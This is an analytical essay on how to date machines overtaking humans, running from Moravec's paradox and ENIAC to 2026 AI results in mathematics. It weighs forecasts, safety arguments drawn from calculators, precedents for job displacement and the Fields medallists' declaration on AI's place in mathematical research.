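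A task's height in this landscape has little to do with how hard it feels. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had observed that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test at an adult level, and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Other writers named this Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, but has had almost no time to refine abstract thought.

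The paradox makes arithmetic a poor measure of machines' progress, because people are bad at arithmetic. By Moravec's figures, the brain is at least 100 trillion times as powerful at its ordinary work as at calculation, a gap of fourteen tenfold increases. If computing power per dollar grows tenfold every five years, as it has on average since the 1940s, machines need 70 years to get from matching people at arithmetic to matching them at what they do best. Counting from ENIAC gives 2016. Counting from the office adding machines of the 1890s, which already beat a clerk with a pen, gives the 1960s, when no machine came close. The later start makes more sense because growth was slow before 1945. But that reason comes from the history of hardware, and the fact that machines overtook human computers adds nothing to the forecast.

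The order of the list also depends on how we date arithmetic. If we date it by ENIAC, arithmetic (1946) comes before chess (1997), recognising objects in photographs (2015) and famous open problems in mathematics (2026). If we date it by language models, arithmetic comes after chess and photographs and at about the same time as the open problems. In 2020, GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs but got most four-digit additions wrong. Arithmetic comes first only if we pick a different machine for each ability, since ENIAC could not play chess and Deep Blue could not label a photograph.

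Hindsight is a further difficulty, because anyone who draws up the list today chooses from tasks at which machines have already overtaken people. Suppose there are a thousand human abilities worth listing and machines have overtaken people at ten. Arranged by date, those ten look like a steady advance. They would look the same if those ten were the only abilities worth listing, or if machines were never going to overtake people at an eleventh. A fair test needs a list written before the results were known.

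Moravec's landscape is such a list for everything after 1998, and its record is mixed. Machines did overtake people at theorem proving before hand-eye coordination. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent review of five kinds of task, rated programs as superhuman at poker and usually at classifying images, but below people at humanlike dexterity except in specific jobs. Conversation fits less well, because Moravec put social interaction on a peak, but language models were holding passable conversations several years before they outdid mathematicians. He could reply that typing to a stranger is only a small part of dealing with people. A record of one success and one probable failure is short, but it is better evidence than a list compiled afterwards.

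Klainerman disputes the second premise. He accepts that machines will increasingly beat people at tasks once used to measure intelligence. But he argues that the great changes in science came from new concepts, and asks what quantity a system would have to optimise to discover calculus or get from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects the opposite. Klainerman reports that Tsimerman said in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, and would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible, but other people will be able to check it.

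Aaronson's claim is better supported than either forecast because it concerns only theorem proving. Its evidence is what machines did in 2026, so it doesn't depend on the comparison with ENIAC.

### From beginner to best

People also use the date to estimate how long machines take to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in 2008 that this could happen very quickly. He wrote that a village idiot and Einstein, whom people place at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, would be almost the same point on a scale that included all possible minds. If he is right, people will have little time to prepare once a machine reaches beginner level at a task.

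AI Impacts tried to measure the interval for individual tasks. Its *Range of human performance* lists studies of chess, Go, draughts, the computer game StarCraft and the diagnosis of an eye disease. For each task, the researchers looked for the dates when a program first attempted it, matched a beginner and beat the best human.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) applies the method to a large collection of labelled photographs. A player gets five guesses at what a picture shows, and scores if one of them is right. To set the beginner's level, the researchers and a few friends took the test. Five people got between 11 and 26 per cent wrong, with a median of 19. For the top human level, the researchers used the better of two annotators in a published study, who had learned many of the categories and got 5.1 per cent wrong. Programs passed the median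 beginner in 2012, with 15.3 per cent wrong, and the annotator in 2015, with 4.5 per cent. They took more than 14 years to reach beginner level and another three to beat the annotator.

These dates rest on the results of six people. The annotator labelled 1,500 images, so chance alone could have moved the 5.1 per cent error rate by about 1.1 points either way, and 4.5 per cent is not clearly better. But Microsoft had a program down to 3.6 per cent by December 2015, so the date still holds. The date for beginners is less certain. The worst of the five players got 26 per cent wrong, which the winner of the annual ImageNet contest matched in 2011. The best got 11 per cent wrong, which programs reached only in about 2013. Programs therefore took between two and four years to go from beginner level to the annotator's level, depending on which player counts as the typical beginner.

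The time before beginner level is even less certain. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* used the same contest and arrived at three years, because it counted from the first contest in 2010. AI Impacts counted from 1998, the date of an early network for recognising images, and warned that it did not know when the first successful program appeared. The two also define a beginner differently. In *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a beginner makes about twice as many errors as the trained annotator, who counts as average.

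Games took much longer. By AI Impacts' dates, programs needed roughly three decades or more to go from beginner to better than any human at both draughts and Go. For a simple form of poker, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives 18 years from better than average to unbeatable. A forecaster using these cases for a new task could choose any figure from two years to more than thirty.

AI Impacts lists no study of arithmetic, where the spread is even wider. In the table, the date when a machine beat the best human calculators is always 1945, when ENIAC was completed, and only the machine that counts as the beginner changes.

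| First machine counted | Date | Years until ENIAC |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal's adder | 1645 | 300 |
| Arithmometer | 1820 | 125 |
| Comptometer | 1890 | 55 |
| Bell Labs relay calculator | 1940 | 5 |

There is a case for each row. When Pascal's machine worked, it added correctly and about as fast as a slow clerk. The Arithmometer was the first machine that offices bought in quantity. The Comptometer added as fast as its operator could press the keys, and the relay calculator was the first of the four to carry out several steps unattended.

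The span varies so much because it depends on how fast machines were improving at the time, as well as on how much people differ. If the best human is *w* times as good as a beginner and machines get *g* times better each year, the passage takes

log *w* / log *g* years.

Nordhaus found that the price of a calculation fell by 0.6 per cent a year before 1945 and by about 36 per cent a year in the following decade. If we treat those rates as the pace of improvement, and assume that the best human calculators are ten times as good as beginners, crossing that range takes about 380 years at the first rate and five at the second, even though the task and the people are the same.

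For language models, the count starts with GPT-3 in 2020 and ends no later than 2026, a span of at most six years. That is close to the five years in the last row of the table only because of the starting point chosen for each count.

A measured span may still help to forecast progress on a similar task that the same technology is being applied to at the same time. The three years for photographs came as large neural networks were transforming the whole field, so that span might have helped a forecaster in 2015 predict progress on medical images, though it would have been little help with folding laundry. Even then, the task has to stay the same throughout, as it did not for summarising text. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates beginner level by programs that copied out the important sentences, and average level by programs that wrote new ones.

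### Eighty years without disaster

Some people also use this history to argue that superhuman AI is no cause for alarm, because machines have been superhuman at arithmetic since the 1940s and have caused no catastrophe. Klainerman makes a related point about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He says that beating its engineers at board games doesn't make it more intelligent than they are, and he thinks predictions that AI will soon kill everyone are irresponsible.

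Anyone who argues from calculators to AI in general has to assume that a machine better than people at everything would resemble a machine better at one thing, only more so. *Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes these two cases. It ranks systems by performance from level 0, "No AI", to level 5, "Superhuman", which means outperforming every person, and separately classes each system as narrow or general. It places AlphaZero at level 5 among narrow systems and the 2023 version of ChatGPT at only level 1 among general ones.

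"Levels of AGI" puts calculator software at level 0 because it does not count it as AI, even though calculators outperform everyone at arithmetic. This looks like the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling something AI once machines can do it. However calculators are classified, their good record does not show that superhuman general AI will be safe. If they are not AI, their record is not evidence about AI. If they are moved to level 5 alongside AlphaZero, their record shows only that narrow superhuman systems can be safe. The paper listed no general systems at level 5, so there was no safety record for them.

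ENIAC's narrowness was also a large part of why it was safe. People chose its problems, plugged in its cables, judged whether the output made sense and decided what to do with it. A language model that writes and runs its own program has taken over part of that work.

Changing the date weakens this argument more than any other. If we count from the first general systems that could match people at arithmetic, the period without disaster shrinks from eighty years to three at most.

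Early computing machines were also used to develop nuclear weapons, which is a reason to question the claim that nothing bad happened. ENIAC's first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, and Los Alamos used punched-card machines in its work on the plutonium bomb, the type that destroyed Nagasaki. People decided to use the machines this way, and the United States might well have built the plutonium bomb with more people at desk calculators instead. But the 1940s shouldn't reassure someone who worries that people will use AI to make weapons.

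The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and expect its effects to spread over decades, because organisations change slowly. They also object to comparing machines with unaided people, since human abilities have always included tools, and on this view a calculator does not overtake the person using it. They think people can keep control of highly capable systems by auditing them, monitoring them and limiting their permissions.

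The history of human computers supports the point about slow change, since Langley still employed them about thirty years after ENIAC. Most of the delay, however, came from preparing problems for the machines. Pocket calculators needed no such preparation and displaced the slide rule at Los Alamos within a few years. Language models take questions in ordinary words, so they may spread more like the pocket calculator than like ENIAC. The history of arithmetic offers no evidence about control, because nobody ever had to limit what an adding machine was allowed to do.

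Klainerman doubts that a catastrophe is imminent mainly because he thinks AI is still far from improving itself without human help. People worry most about a system that does this at a growing rate. His argument does not depend on the record of calculators. He grants that AI systems already improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own software and tests the changes on programming problems. But he compares this with attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components of a cell but are still far from making a cell that sustains itself.

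This argument doesn't depend on the date, but the analogy is questionable. Chemists are trying to start a process that has never run in a laboratory. People already do AI research, and companies can hand their jobs to AI systems one at a time. Whether the research would continue after the last job is handed over depends on the AI systems of 2026, so it can't be determined from the history of calculating machines.

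### Work after the human computers

Two days after OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result, the mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, warned students at Berkeley that the profession they were entering might cease to exist. Quanta Magazine reports that they reacted angrily. The usual consolation is that when machines ended the occupation of human computer, overall employment kept growing and the people in it found other work, often better paid.

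David Autor argued in 2015, in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, that when machines take over some of the tasks in a job, the remaining tasks become more valuable. Langley fits his account well, because faster calculation made it worthwhile to run more wind-tunnel tests, and each test produced film that somebody had to read.

The crossover date is a poor predictor of what happened to the workers. Aberdeen's analyser was faster than people at trajectories by 1940 at the latest, yet over the next few years the Army built up a staff of about 200 human computers. Langley's pool was growing too. The occupation lasted at least another quarter of a century after 1946. Employers stopped using human computers when machines could do the whole job cheaply, including preparation and reading film, and none of the dates for arithmetic marks that moment.

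Total employment is also too coarse a measure to show the loss of a small occupation. In the late 1940s, nearly 60 million Americans had jobs. Nobody counted the human computers, but if there had been 10,000 and all had lost their jobs on the same day, employment would have fallen by about one job in 6,000. Job growth elsewhere would have offset that within weeks. The precedent shows that an economy can absorb the loss of a small occupation, but the worry about AI is that it will affect many large ones at once.

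The best objection to treating ENIAC as a precedent for AI is that workers displaced by AI may have no other work to move to. By Nordhaus's figures, ENIAC could do the arithmetic a person did by hand in an hour for less than a cent in 1996 money. No human computer could have lived on that, so they had to find other work. Several became programmers, a job that was open to them because the machine could not do it. Language models now write programs, and a system that learns new tasks as quickly as people do could also learn whatever work displaced people turn to next.

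The economist Wassily Leontief made this point in 1983 with a comparison to horses. For a long time, new technology created more work for horses, but then engines took over the one thing employers wanted from them, and they had no other job to move to. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász draws on the same period when he compares colleagues who want to keep AI out of research with a coachman who says that the real goal of travel is the journey. Unlike the horse, the coachman could learn to drive. Whether people displaced by AI resemble the coachman or the horse depends on whether any valuable work remains that people do better, or that customers want people to do.

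Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, believe mathematicians will still be needed to formulate questions and decide which ones matter. The War Department said much the same about ENIAC in 1946, and it was right for several decades. But Etingof and Gerovitch concede that AI may eventually be better at choosing questions too.

Their other reasons are more about society than ability. Students like human teachers, universities change slowly, and donors have given money for mathematics posts that universities generally cannot spend on anything else. These reasons could hold even if machines did all the mathematics better, but they don't apply to most jobs; no donor had endowed the computing pool at Langley, for example.

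### The Fields medallists' declaration

The same events led many mathematicians to reconsider what their work is for. On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that he and 24 other Fields Medal winners had signed. The signatories accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that a rush of true-or-false answers could make it harder for new ideas to develop. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September.

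The declaration does not mention arithmetic, but it fits a familiar pattern in which a machine acquires a skill that people admired and experts then say the skill was never what mattered. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, points out that mathematicians had chosen the problems themselves, that each carried a prize of a million dollars, and that the rules did not exclude computers. He says nobody complained until a machine won. Juhász agrees about the timing. He writes that most of his colleagues used to rank solving problems above building theories, and that the view that problems are mere proxies began to circulate once AI had overtaken people in some areas.

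Both get the timing wrong, because the opinion is much older. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, August 2026) quotes the geometer William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". Thurston measured success by whether people came to think more clearly. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026), Bessis describes a theorem of his own that was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part had been sensing that something like it must be true.

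But the profession did not reward people for understanding. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about the purpose of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he objects that departments count papers and journals compete for results, and that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) goes further and calls what machines now produce the "residue" of mathematical work, which people in the field's economy had mistaken for the product long before anyone trained a model.

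Employers kept testing applicants in arithmetic long after educated people had begun to call it mechanical, because it was a sign of other abilities. Tao gives the same explanation for the standing of famous mathematical problems. Anyone who solved one had normally invented a new method, which other people then learned, taught and applied, so rewarding the solution also encouraged the rest of this work. He invokes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

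Pagel reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in the version written for the proof checker Lean, runs to 17 million lines, which no human has read. Alpöge estimates that a readable version would take more than 250,000 pages. At a hundred pages a day, reading it would take almost seven years. Pagel expects the proof to contain new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where.

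Not every mathematician accepts the declaration's order of priorities. Gowers, another Fields medallist, says in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that some mathematicians want understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand. He had described this range of attitudes a quarter of a century earlier. Machines have taken over the problem solving that was the first group's goal, and Gowers, who feels closer to that group, doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is wrong.

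Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind whose reply appears alongside Doğan's, is one of the few to place the events in a history that includes calculation. He lists geometric construction, symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proof as earlier changes in what counts as mathematical understanding, and regards AI as the next. His example of a skill that lost its value is finding longitude, the problem Maskelyne's computers filled in their forms to help solve. Anyone with a phone can now find it by satellite, and few people miss the old method. Nguyen thinks that if famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, that is itself a discovery about how much ingenuity the problems required.

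The longitude example works because a navigator wanted only the answer, and a ship's position is just as useful if nobody aboard understands how the device found it. A mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true still has most of the work to do after getting an unreadable proof. Tao proposes that nobody should publish such a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. A machine working alone could never satisfy that rule, however good its proofs, just as no machine could have satisfied Jefferson in 1949 by writing a good sonnet. But Jefferson was setting a test for machines, while Tao wants to make sure at least one person has understood the proof.
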